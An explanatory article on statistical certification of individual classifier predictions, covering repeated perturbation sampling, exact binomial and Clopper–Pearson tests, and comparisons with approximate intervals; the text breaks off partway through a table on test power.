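# Certifying or abstaining on individual predictions with repeated sampling and exact binomial tests

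## The question asked about a single prediction

A classifier, today usually a neural network trained on labelled examples, assigns an input such as a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. It returns a class for every input, even when a trivial change to the input would have produced a different class. Repeated sampling can identify these fragile predictions by making many slightly altered copies of the input, running the classifier on each, and counting how often the class changes. Two statistical tests on the count then show whether the prediction meets a stated standard of stability, fails it, or is still undecided on the copies drawn so far.

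The concern goes back to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that lead the classifier to a wrong class. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, give the example of a self-driving car that mistakes a subtly altered stop sign for a speed limit sign. An attacker can search for such changes, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, point out that random perturbations also arise without an attacker, for instance from sensor noise.

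### Why ask for a proportion

The strictest standard would require that no allowed change to the input alters the class. Checking every change is infeasible. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. Even if each pixel could take only two values, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ versions of the image, or about 10²³⁶. Mu and Lim put the number of neighbours at over 10²⁰⁰. For the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, another standard collection, a common rule lets each of the 3,072 colour values move up to 8 steps out of 255 in either direction. That gives 17 choices per value and roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ neighbours.

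Researchers have two ways to avoid checking every neighbour individually. An adversarial attack searches for a neighbour that changes the class. Finding one settles the question, but if the attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Formal verification tries to prove, for the whole set of neighbours at once, that none changes the class. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, note that this problem is NP-hard, so it is unlikely that any algorithm can solve it in time polynomial in the size of the network. A later paper, *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, still describes large neural networks as beyond the scope of traditional formal verification.

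Webb and colleagues also object to the yes-or-no question itself, and their objection would hold even with unlimited computation. The answer is the same for a network with one bad neighbour in 10²³⁶ as for a network with bad neighbours everywhere. They proposed asking instead how probable a violation is when the neighbour is drawn at random from a stated distribution.

These two questions can have very different answers. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, attacked an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, which then classified only 1.25% of test images correctly. Yet they estimated that the network classified at least 99% of random perturbations correctly for 79.17% of test images. Most of those images do have nearby perturbations that the network misclassifies, but such perturbations are rare.

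*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) lists four questions about the region around an input: whether it contains an adversarial example, how large it can grow before it contains one, which neighbour gives the highest prediction loss, and what proportion of the neighbours are adversarial. Random sampling suits only the last question, because the others concern extreme cases that random draws will probably miss.

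### The terms

Let the classifier be denoted by h and the input by x. The *neighbourhood* of x is the set of allowed perturbed versions of x, together with the distribution used to sample them. A common choice is the uniform distribution over all images whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most a fixed amount. Rotations or colour shifts can also define a neighbourhood.

The *reference class*, c, is the class against which one compares the perturbed predictions. It may be the true label, the prediction on the clean (unperturbed) input, or the most common class in the neighbourhood. The *minority proportion*, p, is the true probability that a perturbed copy x′ receives any other class:

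p = P(h(x′) ≠ c), where x′ is a random draw from the neighbourhood of x.

This is a fixed number that nobody can observe directly. In Zhao's frequentist reading, it is the share of changed predictions across infinitely many independent draws.

The *threshold*, κ, is the largest minority proportion that the user will tolerate, and *probabilistic robustness* is the property that p ≤ κ. Robey and colleagues, who write ρ for κ, report results at 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) explains why the threshold has to be below one half. At κ = 0.5, two classes could each hold half of the neighbourhood, and two contradictory predictions would both pass as robust. When κ is below one half, at most one class can pass, so a clean prediction that passes is also the most common class in the neighbourhood.

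The *significance level*, α, is the permitted probability that chance in the sampling produces a false verdict in one direction, either passing x when p is above κ or failing x when p is at most κ. It is easy to confuse with κ, the limit on how often perturbed copies may change class, especially because people often give both the same value (Mu and Lim set both to 0.1 in their experiments). A larger sample allows a smaller α, but it doesn't change p or show what κ should be. Mu and Lim consider this a drawback of the whole approach, since κ needs its own justification and complicates the evaluation.

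The choice of reference class matters most on inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose it labels a cat as a dog, both on the clean image and on every perturbed copy. Then p is 0 when measured against the clean prediction and 1 when measured against the true label. In *PRBench*, a benchmark of 229 trained models, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call such cases "robustly wrong" and compute their scores only over inputs whose clean versions the model classifies correctly. They suspect that Robey and colleagues' code included the misclassified inputs as well, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

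Zhang and Sun prove that a classifier with the best possible probabilistic robustness always returns the most common class. Nobody knows in advance which class that is, so a program has to estimate it from a separate batch of draws. Using the same draws both to choose the class and to count disagreements with it would bias the count downwards.

### Why the count is binomial

Draw one perturbed copy at random and run the classifier on it. With probability p the class differs from c, and with probability 1 − p it agrees. A trial with two outcomes and a fixed probability is a Bernoulli trial, like one toss of a biased coin. Now draw n copies and let K be the number that change class. Because the draws are independent, any particular sequence with k changes and n − k agreements has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. There are C(n, k) = n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, and so

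P(K = k) = C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

This is the binomial distribution. The derivation does not depend on the number of pixels, the architecture of the network, or the shape of the region in which the class changes, so for the same p, an image with a million pixels needs no more draws than one with 784.

The derivation needs independent draws. A sampler that moves from one perturbed copy to the next in small steps, like the one Webb and colleagues use for very rare violations, produces correlated copies, and a plain count of those does not follow the formula. The classifier must also stay the same throughout, because updating its weights halfway would give the earlier and later draws different values of p.

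The sampling distribution has to stay fixed too, and this is probably where most trouble arises in practice, since p depends on the distribution as much as on the model. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, with ordinary training on CIFAR-10. Under uniform noise of radius 0.1, the class stayed correct in 61.65% of draws on average. Under Gaussian noise of the same nominal radius the figure was 44.2%. A certificate for one kind of noise therefore doesn't carry over to another. (The distribution may differ between inputs, as camera noise does when it grows in the darker parts of a picture, so long as it stays put while the program samples any one of them.)

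Wang and colleagues object that all earlier studies assumed the perturbation distribution was known, which it rarely is in practice. They instead search a family of distributions for the one that makes the model look least robust. If the family includes every distribution, the search can put all the probability on a single adversarial example wherever one exists, and the question becomes the worst-case one again. Someone therefore still has to decide which distributions are realistic. The binomial tests take that decision as given, so their results hold only relative to it.

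### Before deployment and at run time

*Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) distinguishes certification after training from certification at inference time, where each prediction of a deployed system has its own certificate. For the sampling method, the two differ mostly in what the tester knows.

Before deployment, the tester has a test set with true labels. The true label is the natural reference class, and a pass means that the classifier is right on nearly all perturbed copies of the input. At run time there is no true label, so the reference class has to be the clean prediction or the most common class in the neighbourhood. A pass then means only that the prediction is stable, so a cat that the classifier consistently mistakes for a dog would pass.

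Computation time also matters more when each prediction must be certified as it is made. A thousand draws mean a thousand extra runs of the classifier. An overnight evaluation has time for these, but a car approaching a junction may not, even if the copies run in parallel. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* is sceptical about adding certificates to a model after training, because the procedures fast enough for run time work best on models trained for them. Sampling does not need such training.

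### The procedure in outline

1. Fix the neighbourhood, the rule for the reference class, κ, α, and a budget, meaning the largest number of copies the program may draw.
2. Draw n copies, run the classifier on each, and count those that receive a class other than c.
3. Run the *left-tail test*. If the count is too low to be plausible for any p above κ, the input is *certified*.
4. Run the *right-tail test*. If the count is too high to be plausible for any p at or below κ, the input is *refuted*.
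5. If neither test rejects, the input is *undecided*. Draw more copies and return to the tests, until one of them rejects or the budget ends.

With κ = 0.05, α = 0.05 and a single batch of 100 copies, the exact binomial probabilities give a verdict of certified for a count of 0 or 1, refuted for 10 or more, and undecided for 2 to 9. A count of 4 is undecided even though 4% is below 5%, because an input with p exactly at 5% produces four or fewer changes about 44% of the time. The two tests can't both reject on the same count as long as α is below one half.

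Each return to the tests in step 5 creates another chance of a false verdict, so the overall error rate can rise above α unless the tests are adjusted for the repetition.

### Verdicts and actions

Certified, refuted and undecided describe the evidence about a prediction. What a system does next is a separate decision that depends on the stakes. The simplest policy is to return the prediction when the input is certified and otherwise to *abstain*, meaning to withhold the prediction. This policy treats refuted and undecided inputs the same, although the evidence about them is different. More sampling may certify an undecided input. On a refuted input, the data already point to a minority proportion above the threshold, and more samples would mostly confirm it. If a log records only "abstained", nobody can tell from it whether the model is fragile or the sampling budget was too small.

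Instead of abstaining, a system could pass the case to a person or ask for a second photograph. In *Robust and Accurate*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues describe an architecture that chooses between two models for each input. One is a smoothed classifier, which returns the class it predicts most often under random noise and comes with guarantees. The other is a standard model, which is more accurate but has no guarantees. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they report 80.0% accuracy on unperturbed images and 28.2% certifiable accuracy. The system always answers, and the user has to keep track of which answers come with a guarantee.

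### How the method took shape

Interest in proportions predates the tests. Webb and colleagues estimated violation probabilities in 2018, and *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) still credits them with the statistical framework. They studied extremely rare violations, which take too many draws to estimate by plain counting, so they used a technique that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) used "probabilistic robustness" to name a property of the whole input distribution and explicitly intended it for settings without an attacker.

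In 2022, Robey and colleagues applied the threshold to each input separately. They measured average accuracy using 100 perturbed copies of each test image, and Mu and Lim describe Robey and colleagues' threshold check as using a sample mean of the same size. A sample mean alone includes no margin for sampling error. At κ = 0.01, an input passes if at most one copy in 100 changes class, so an input with p = 0.02, twice the tolerated proportion, would pass about 40% of the time. *PRoA* (2022) replaced the fixed sample with an ongoing hypothesis test that doesn't require choosing a sample size in advance. In 2023, Zhang, Zhang and Sun proposed certifying probabilistic robustness at run time.

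Mu and Lim (2024) introduced the exact binomial test to this problem in *Towards Precise Observations of Neural Model Robustness in Classification*. They used the clean prediction as the reference class and enlarged the sample until the test rejected in one of its tails. Their 2025 paper keeps the exact test but compares against the true label. The caption of the 2024 results table gives a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, but every robustness figure in the table is identical to one that Robey and colleagues had published for a tolerance of 0.05. The table is therefore not evidence of how the exact test performs, and the case for the test rests on the binomial distribution itself.

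## The two exact binomial tests

Suppose a tester fixes the sample size n before drawing anything, and then finds that k of the n perturbed copies change class. The left-tail and right-tail tests both measure how implausible that count is with a *p-value*, which is the probability of a count at least as extreme as the observed one if the hypothesis under test were true. (The letter in "p-value" has nothing to do with the minority proportion p.)

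For certification the hypothesis under test is p > κ and the extreme counts are the low ones. For refutation it is p ≤ κ and they are the high ones:

left-tail p-value = P(K ≤ k) at p = κ, which is the sum of C(n, i) κⁱ(1 − κ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ over i = 0, …, k

right-tail p-value = P(K ≥ k) at p = κ, which is the sum of the same terms over i = k, …, n

The input is certified if the left-tail p-value is at most α, refuted if the right-tail p-value is at most α, and undecided otherwise. These tests are called "exact" because they compute the p-values directly from the binomial distribution instead of using a normal approximation.

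Both sums include the term for k, so they add up to 1 + P(K = k). Because this total is more than 1, the two sums can't both be below one half, so the two verdicts never contradict each other when α is below one half.

### Why the calculation uses p = κ

The hypothesis "p is above κ" covers a range of values. With κ = 0.05, p could be 0.051 or 0.9, and each value gives a different probability of seeing k changes or fewer. The formulas use only p = κ. This is enough if no value above κ gives a larger probability, so the proof has to show that P(K ≤ k) falls as p rises.

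The probability that K is at most k cannot increase as p increases. To see why, suppose each of the n copies gets its own random number, uniform between 0 and 1, and we count the copies whose number is below p. Each copy is counted with probability p, independently of the others, so the total has the same binomial distribution as K. If we raise p to p′ and keep the same random numbers, every copy that was counted before is still counted, so the total cannot go down.

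Calculus gives the rate of the fall. The derivative of each term in the sum is n times the difference between two neighbouring binomial probabilities for n − 1 draws. When the terms are added up from 0 to k, everything cancels except the last piece:

d/dp P(K ≤ k) = −n C(n − 1, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵏ.

For k below n and p strictly between 0 and 1, this is negative, so P(K ≤ k) strictly decreases as p increases. By the same argument, P(K ≥ k) increases with p. A false certificate is therefore most likely when p is barely above κ, and a false refutation is most likely when p = κ.

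In the earlier example of 100 copies with κ and α both at 0.05, a certifying count (0 or 1) has probability 3.7% at p = 0.05, 1.5% at p = 0.06 and about 0.03% at p = 0.10.

### What α limits

Let c be the largest count that certifies and r the smallest count that refutes. Both follow from n, κ and α before any sampling. The boundary argument then gives two guarantees:

- if p > κ, then P(certified) = P(K ≤ c) ≤ α;
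- if p ≤ κ, then P(refuted) = P(K ≥ r) ≤ α.

The probabilities are over the random choice of copies, with the input, the classifier and p held fixed. For a given input, p is on one side of κ or the other, so only one kind of false verdict is possible and running both tests does not double the risk. The guarantees depend on n being fixed in advance.

Testing at α = 0.05 limits the chance that a non-robust input is certified to 5%. This does not mean that a certified input has a 95% probability of being robust, because that probability also depends on the mix of inputs tested. Suppose 1,000 inputs all have p = 0.06, and each is tested with 100 copies at κ = 0.05. About 15 of them receive certificates, all of which are false. If 100 of the inputs had p = 0.02 instead, about 40 of those would be certified along with about 14 of the other 900, so about a quarter of the certificates would be false.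 In both cases the test certifies about 1.5% of the non-robust inputs, which is within α.

Mu and Lim's 2024 paper correctly bounds the probability of a robust verdict given that p exceeds κ. Their 2025 paper gives the same inequality but adds that α "also represents the failure rate of our conclusion", and one of its tables gives α as an upper bound on the probability that the input is not robust. *PRoA* makes a similar mistake in its definition of probabilistic robustness, which requires the misclassification probability to be below the tolerance "with probability at least 1 − δ", although the misclassification probability is a fixed number. Its theorem is sound because the randomness there is in the samples. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) states that confidence intervals give no guarantee, after the fact,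 about any individual estimate.

Calculating a probability for this particular input requires a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of p was before sampling. The exact tests don't use a prior, so they can't produce such a probability.

### The same verdicts from Clopper–Pearson bounds

A p-value tells the user whether the input passes at one κ. It is often more useful to know which values of κ it would pass at. To find out, keep the count fixed and run the left-tail test at every possible threshold. Since P(K ≤ k) falls continuously as p rises, there is one value U at which it equals α:

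P(K ≤ k) = α at p = U.

The test certifies, meaning the left-tail p-value is at most α, exactly when U ≤ κ. Similarly, L is the value of p at which P(K ≥ k) = α, and the right-tail test refutes exactly when L ≥ κ. When k = 0, there is no evidence against small values of p, so L is 0, and U is 1 − α^(1/n). When k = n, U is 1.

U and L are the one-sided *Clopper–Pearson* bounds, which C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson introduced in 1934. Software usually computes U as the 1 − α quantile of the beta distribution Beta(k + 1, n − k), and L as the α quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1). The *coverage* of a bound or interval is the probability, over repeated samples, that it contains the true p. Each Clopper–Pearson bound has coverage of at least 1 − α for every p.

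A user can therefore choose κ after seeing U without breaking the guarantee. If U is 0.03, the input passes at every threshold of 0.03 or higher, and the resulting statements are all true whenever p is at most U. The guarantee does not cover choosing n after seeing the data.

By default, most software reports the two-sided interval, which puts α/2 in each tail (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001, *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*). Someone who reads verdicts off a standard 95% interval is therefore running each test at 2.5%, which is valid but stricter than intended.

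### Two changes in thirty copies

Mu and Lim illustrate the exact test with κ = 0.01, n = 30 and k = 2. At p = 0.01, the probabilities of the lowest counts are

P(K = 0) = 0.99³⁰ = 0.7397

P(K = 1) = 30 × 0.01 × 0.99²⁹ = 0.2242

P(K = 2) = 435 × 0.01² × 0.99²⁸ = 0.0328

The left-tail p-value is the sum of all three, 0.9967, which is far above 0.05, so there is no certificate. The right-tail p-value is 1 − 0.7397 − 0.2242 = 0.0361, which is below 0.05, so the test refutes the input. This makes sense, since two changes in 30 is 6.7%, well over the tolerated 1%.

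| Changes in 30 copies | Left-tail p-value | Right-tail p-value | Verdict at κ = 0.01, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.740 | 1 | undecided |
| 1 | 0.964 | 0.260 | undecided |
| 2 | 0.997 | 0.036 | refuted |
| 3 | 0.9998 | 0.003 | refuted |

With so small a κ, 30 copies are too few to certify the input at any count. The bounds are L = 0.0120 and U ≈ 0.195. The default two-sided 95% interval starts at 0.0082, so a tester who used it by mistake would call the input undecided.

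Mu and Lim report the left-tail p-value of 0.9967 and correctly conclude that the test fails to reject. They do not compute the right-tail p-value for this example, but instead compare the exact test with the *Agresti–Coull interval*, a normal approximation. This method adds z²/2 imaginary changes and z²/2 imaginary agreements, where z is the normal quantile for the chosen confidence level, and then takes the adjusted proportion plus or minus z standard errors. With z = 1.645, the adjusted proportion is (2 + 1.353)/(30 + 2.706) = 0.1025 and the standard error is 0.0530, so the interval runs from 0.0153 to 0.190.

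The lower bound, 0.0153, is above κ. Mu and Lim take this as grounds for rejecting "p > κ", which would certify the input, and they conclude that the approximation overstates the evidence where the exact test stays conservative. This confuses the tails. If even the lower end of the plausible range exceeds 0.01, the data support p above 0.01, which is what the exact right-tail test found as well. A certificate would need the *upper* bound to be at or below κ, and 0.190 is far above it. The two methods agree on both questions. (The paper's p-value formula has a related slip: its label has a "greater than" sign, but the sum runs from 0 to k and is the correct left tail.)

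The mistake affects the comparison but not the exact test itself. The underlying worry still has some merit, as a small change to the example shows. If κ is 0.015 and everything else stays the same, the Agresti–Coull lower bound still exceeds κ, so the approximation refutes the input. The exact right-tail p-value is now 0.074, so the exact test does not refute it. When p is exactly 0.015, the approximation would wrongly refute the input 7.4% of the time, against a nominal 5%.

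### The case for approximations

Many statisticians prefer approximate intervals to exact ones. The weakest approximation is the one in most textbooks, the *Wald interval*, which is the sample proportion plus or minus z estimated standard errors. Its coverage is erratic. Brown and colleagues show that for p = 0.005, the coverage of the nominal 95% interval rises slowly to 0.945 at n = 591, then drops to 0.792 at n = 592. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) rules it out for general use. It remains common in machine learning, where *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) counts it among both the most widely used and the worst methods.

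The Wald interval is dangerous for certificates. When no copy changes class, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 0, so a tester using it would certify the input at any κ, however few copies they drew. Suppose κ = 0.01 and p = 0.05, five times the limit. With 30 copies, there is a 21% chance that none changes class, in which case the tester would wrongly issue a certificate.

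Better approximations avoid this. The *Wilson interval*, also called the score interval, computes the standard error at each candidate value of p instead of at the sample proportion. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, compared it with the Clopper–Pearson and Wald intervals by averaging coverage over all values of p from 0 to 1. For nominal 95% intervals and n = 30, the average was 0.973 for Clopper–Pearson, 0.952 for Wilson and 0.875 for Wald. At n = 100, Clopper–Pearson still averaged 0.965, and Wilson averaged 0.951.

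Agresti and Coull argue that most people who use a 95% interval expect it to be right about 95% of the time over many problems, and care less about the worst possible p. By that standard, the Wilson interval achieves its stated coverage and is shorter at small n, while the Clopper–Pearson interval is longer than necessary. Their own interval simplifies Wilson's for teaching. Brown and colleagues call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative" and recommend Wilson or the Bayesian Jeffreys interval for samples of up to 40, and Agresti–Coull for larger ones. For 2 changes in 30, the Jeffreys interval is 0.014 to 0.197, so it too puts p above 0.01.

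### The case against them for certificates

As their one exception, Brown and colleagues say Clopper–Pearson may suit someone who demands that coverage never fall below the stated level. George Casella argues in a comment printed with their paper that people should demand this, writing that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". In another comment, Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta make the same argument and dispute the premise that too much coverage is as bad as too little.

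This exception seems to be the normal case for certificates, because a certificate is a claim about one input and the user does not know that input's p. Average coverage protects the user only if the values of p that come up in practice resemble those used to compute the average. Agresti and Coull got similar results when they repeated their comparison with weights concentrated near p = 0.1, but thresholds such as 0.01 are lower still, and the Wilson interval can have poor coverage near zero. At n = 100, its coverage drops to 0.838 for p close to 0.002, because a single change in 100 copies is enough to push the whole interval above the true p. A right-tail test built on this interval, with κ at that value, would wrongly refute about 16% of the time, compared with a nominal one-tail rate of 2.5%.

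The Wilson bound can also certify a prediction when the exact test does not. Take κ = 0.01, α = 0.05 and 280 copies, none of which change class. The one-sided Wilson upper bound is z²/(n + z²) = 0.0096, which is below κ, so it certifies. The exact left-tail p-value is 0.99²⁸⁰ = 0.060, which is above α, so the exact test does not. Brown and colleagues warn that the skewness of the binomial distribution matters more for one-sided intervals than for two-sided ones. Their recommendations are for two-sided intervals, but certifying and refuting are one-sided decisions.

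Agresti–Coull does better than Wilson in this example. Its upper bound is 0.0115, even more cautious than the exact 0.0106. So Mu and Lim's charge that it overstates robustness fails here too, although its behaviour varies with the count and it comes with no general guarantee. (They attribute its use to *PRoA*, but the theorem behind *PRoA*'s guarantee is a version of Hoeffding's inequality, a different tool.)

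Hoeffding's inequality is a simple formula that also carries a guarantee. For n fixed in advance, it bounds the gap between the sample proportion and p without a normal approximation, but the bound is loose. With 100 copies, no changes and α = 0.05, the one-sided upper bound is 0.122 from Hoeffding and 0.030 from Clopper–Pearson, so the input would need a threshold about four times as high to pass with Hoeffding.

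Two further arguments for approximations are weak in this setting. The first is that they are easier to calculate, but a computer evaluates a binomial sum in almost no time compared with hundreds of runs of a neural network. The second is that exact intervals can be needlessly wide, which wastes information when data are scarce. A medical researcher with 30 patients may be unable to recruit more, but a tester with an undecided input can usually run a larger batch of copies. This argument is somewhat stronger at run time, when extra copies may take too long. Even then, using an approximation replaces a guaranteed error rate with an approximate one, and the system's designers should say so.

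### Why exact tests are conservative

The sums are exact, but the error rates they produce are usually below α. A count of n copies can take only n + 1 values, so only a limited set of error rates is possible. With 100 copies and κ = 0.05, certifying on a count of 0 or 1 gives a worst-case false-certificate rate of 3.7%, and extending the rule to a count of 2 raises the rate to 11.8%. No cut-off gives exactly 5%, so the test uses the one that gives 3.7%. Refuting on a count of 10 or more gives a worst-case error rate of 2.8%, and refuting on 9 or more gives 6.3%.

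The same jumps appear in the coverage of the bounds. Plotted against p, the coverage has a saw-tooth shape, which *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) attributes to the discreteness of the count. Every non-random method has this shape. Clopper–Pearson coverage is at least 1 − α for every p and strictly greater for almost every p. *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) explains that "exact" means coverage never falls below 1 − α, not that it equals 1 − α.

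Some two-sided intervals recover part of the loss without giving up the guarantee. Corcoran and Mehta favour the Blyth–Still–Casella interval, which may split α unevenly between the tails. Its coverage never falls below 95%, and for n = 25 the interval is at most about 0.025 longer on average than the Jeffreys interval. Uneven splitting does not help with a one-sided verdict, where all of α is already in a single tail. Voráček notes that no deterministic method can achieve tighter bounds than Clopper–Pearson at the same guaranteed level.

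A common compromise is the *mid-P* value, which counts only half the probability of the observed count. Agresti and Coull consider it a reasonable choice, particularly when p may be close to 0 or 1, and find an average coverage of 0.958 at n = 30. But it does not guarantee that the error rate stays within the nominal level. With 100 copies and κ = 0.05, the mid-P value for a count of 9 is 0.046, so the test refutes, and its true worst-case error rate is 6.3%, which the exact test avoids.

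### Reaching α exactly with a random number

The tester can remove the conservativeness completely by randomizing when the count is 2. At p = 0.05, a count of 0 or 1 has probability 0.0371 and a count of exactly 2 has probability 0.0812, so the error rate is below 5% without certifying on a count of 2 and above 5% if the tester always does. Certifying on a count of 2 with probability (0.05 − 0.0371)/0.0812, about 16%, makes the error rate exactly 5%.

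Voráček builds this into the Clopper–Pearson bounds, following an idea that W. L. Stevens published in 1950. The program draws one extra number W, uniform between 0 and 1, and replaces the left-tail p-value with

P(K < k) + W · P(K = k), at p = κ.

This expression equals the ordinary p-value when W is 1 and gets smaller as W decreases. Solving for the p at which it equals α gives a randomized upper bound, which lies between the ordinary bounds for neighbouring counts. Voráček proves that this bound's coverage is exactly 1 − α for every p. He also proves that no other method with the same coverage guarantee is better at excluding values above the true p. The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful test between two hypotheses.

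His illustration uses 100 samples and α = 0.001. He states it for the probability of the most common class, which corresponds to 1 − p here. If none of the 100 copies changes class, the ordinary upper bound on p is 1 − 0.001^(1/100), or about 0.067. Any other count gives a higher bound, so for every p below 0.067 the bound is right whatever the count, and its coverage is 100% when 99.9% would be enough. This region matters most for certificates because robust inputs have small p. Voráček compared the two versions on 500 CIFAR-10 images and found the largest difference among inputs whose noisy copies nearly all received the same class.

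With the randomized version, the bound for a count of 0 depends on W: it is 0.067 for W = 1, 0.060 for W = 0.5 and 0.023 for W = 0.01. If W is 0.001 or less, the bound is 0, which amounts to claiming that a perturbed copy has zero probability of changing class. A hundred unchanged copies cannot justify that claim. The guarantee still holds because such small values of W are rare enough to fit within the permitted error of 0.1%, but anyone who sees W can tell that the certificate came from luck and not from the classifier.

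The verdict then no longer depends only on the data. Two testers with the same count, the same κ and the same α can reach different verdicts, and an auditor who has only the count cannot check either one. In another comment on Brown and colleagues' paper, Thomas Santner stresses that a system of intervals should give consistent answers across users. He was writing about symmetry between successes and failures, but the concern applies at least as strongly here. Some randomness in the verdict is unavoidable, because a second batch of copies would probably produce a different count, but W adds randomness that, unlike the count, carries no information about p.

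Randomization also makes cheating easy. On a count of 2 out of 100, a single draw of W certifies about 16% of the time. A tester who draws W up to ten times and keeps any success gets a certificate about 82% of the time, without running the classifier again. To prevent this, the program has to fix W before sampling and record it with the count. Even then, someone whose input was left undecided only because W came out high has a fair complaint. Such complaints matter little when a score is averaged over thousands of inputs, because the luck roughly evens out, but the ordinary tests are easier to defend for a verdict on a single input. With those tests, a larger batch, its size fixed in advance, usually brings the actual error rate closer to α.

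## Why some inputs remain undecided

An undecided verdict means only that neither test rejected its hypothesis. If the right-tail test fails to refute an input's robustness, that does not show the input is probably robust. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, reminds biologists that a p-value can be evidence against the hypothesis under test but never for it. *Statistical significance and its critics* gives the reason: the test may have had little chance of rejecting the hypothesis even if it was false.

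Take κ = 0.01, α = 0.05 and a batch of 299 copies. If no copy changes class, the left-tail p-value is 0.0495 and the input is certified. A single change raises it to 0.199, so only a count of 0 certifies. On the other side, 7 changes give a right-tail p-value of 0.032, which refutes the input, while 6 changes give 0.082, which does not. Counts from 1 to 6 form the *undecided band*. How often the count lands in it depends on p:

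| True p | Certified | Undecided | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 86.1% | 13.9% | under 0.1% |
| 0.002 | 55.0% | 45.0% | under 0.1% |
| 0.005 | 22.3% | 77.6% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 5.0% | 91.8% | 3.2% |
| 0.02 | 0.2% | 60.7% | 39.0% |
| 0.05 | under 0.1% | 0.7% | 99.3% |

If a tester ran only the right-tail test and passed every input that it did not refute, an input with p = 0.02, twice the limit, would pass 61% of the time. If the tester required a certificate, the same input would pass 0.2% of the time. This is why the certification test starts from the hypothesis that p is above κ and certifies an input only if the data reject that hypothesis. Halsey recommends equivalence tests to biologists for much the same reason. In those tests, the researcher states how large an effect would matter and then tries to reject effects of that size.

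Treating undecided inputs as fragile would also be wrong. An input with p = 0.002 is at one fifth of the allowed maximum, but a test with 299 copies still leaves it undecided 45% of the time.

### The smallest batch that can certify

The best possible result for an input is that no copy changes class. The left-tail p-value is then (1 − κ)ⁿ, so even a perfect result certifies only if

(1 − κ)ⁿ ≤ α.

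Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − κ), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − κ).

Rounding up gives the minimum batch:

| κ | Minimum n at α = 0.05 | Minimum n at α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 66 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 135 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 688 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 69,075 |

For small κ, ln(1 − κ) is close to −κ, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so at α = 0.05 the minimum is about 3/κ copies. Lowering α from 0.05 to 0.001 makes false certificates fifty times rarer but multiplies the minimum by only 2.3, whereas a κ ten times smaller requires about ten times as many copies.

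Medical researchers face the same limit when no patient in a small trial has a given adverse event. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* applies the Clopper–Pearson upper bound to this case. With 30 patients and α = 0.05, the upper bound on the event's true rate is 9.5%, which is not very reassuring if the event is serious.

Robey and colleagues used 100 copies per image, which would be enough for a certificate at κ = 0.1 or 0.05. At κ = 0.01, the strictest tolerance they report, no result from 100 copies would be enough. At κ = 0.0001, giving every image in a test set of 10,000 a chance of a certificate would take about 300 million runs of the classifier.

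Refutation has no comparable minimum when κ is small. If the tester fixes n at 5 or fewer and κ is 0.01, a single change is enough to refute, because five copies of an input with p = 0.01 include at least one change only 4.9% of the time. With a budget below 299 copies, the tester can therefore show that an input fails at κ = 0.01 but never that it passes, so even a perfectly stable input remains undecided.

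A batch of exactly 299 copies can be certified only if it contains no changes. Certifying with one change requires 473 copies, and with two changes, 628. The observed proportions of changes are then 0.21% and 0.32%, well below the certified limit of 1%. This gap allows for sampling error and narrows as batches grow.

In *CC-Cert*, Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021) give the number of samples required as a reason to look for another method. They point out that a Clopper–Pearson bound of 10⁻⁴ takes at least 10,000 transformed copies of an image, even if none of them misleads the classifier. The usual confidence levels require more than that. If the prediction stays the same on all 10,000 copies, the bound holds with only 63% confidence, and 95% confidence takes the 29,956 copies in the table.

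Pautov and colleagues' alternative gets more information from each run by recording how far the network's probability for each class moves, not just whether the top class changes. If these probabilities hardly ever move even part of the way towards a change of class, a full change must be even rarer, and a Chernoff-type bound puts an upper limit on its probability. With 30 batches of 200 copies per image, they report failure bounds below 10⁻¹⁰ for 64.6% of their CIFAR-10 test images under random rotations of up to 10 degrees. Reaching such a bound by counting class changes would take about 30 billion copies per image.

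The smaller sample size depends on a theorem that assumes a certain exponential function of the movement has a standard deviation about as large as its mean. Testing 6,000 copies can't establish this when the events that would violate it are rare. If one copy in 10,000 changes class abruptly while the output for the others barely moves, there is a 55% chance that none of the 6,000 copies changes class. The binomial count needs larger samples because it assumes nothing about how the network's output varies.

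### Why more copies can lower the chance of a certificate

The *power* of a test is the probability that it rejects a hypothesis that is in fact false. For the left-tail test, it is the chance of certifying an input whose p really is below κ. One would expect it to rise with every extra copy, but for κ = 0.01 and α = 0.05 it behaves like this:

| Copies | Largest count that certifies | Chance of a certificate at p = 0.002 | Chance of a certificate at p = 0.01 |
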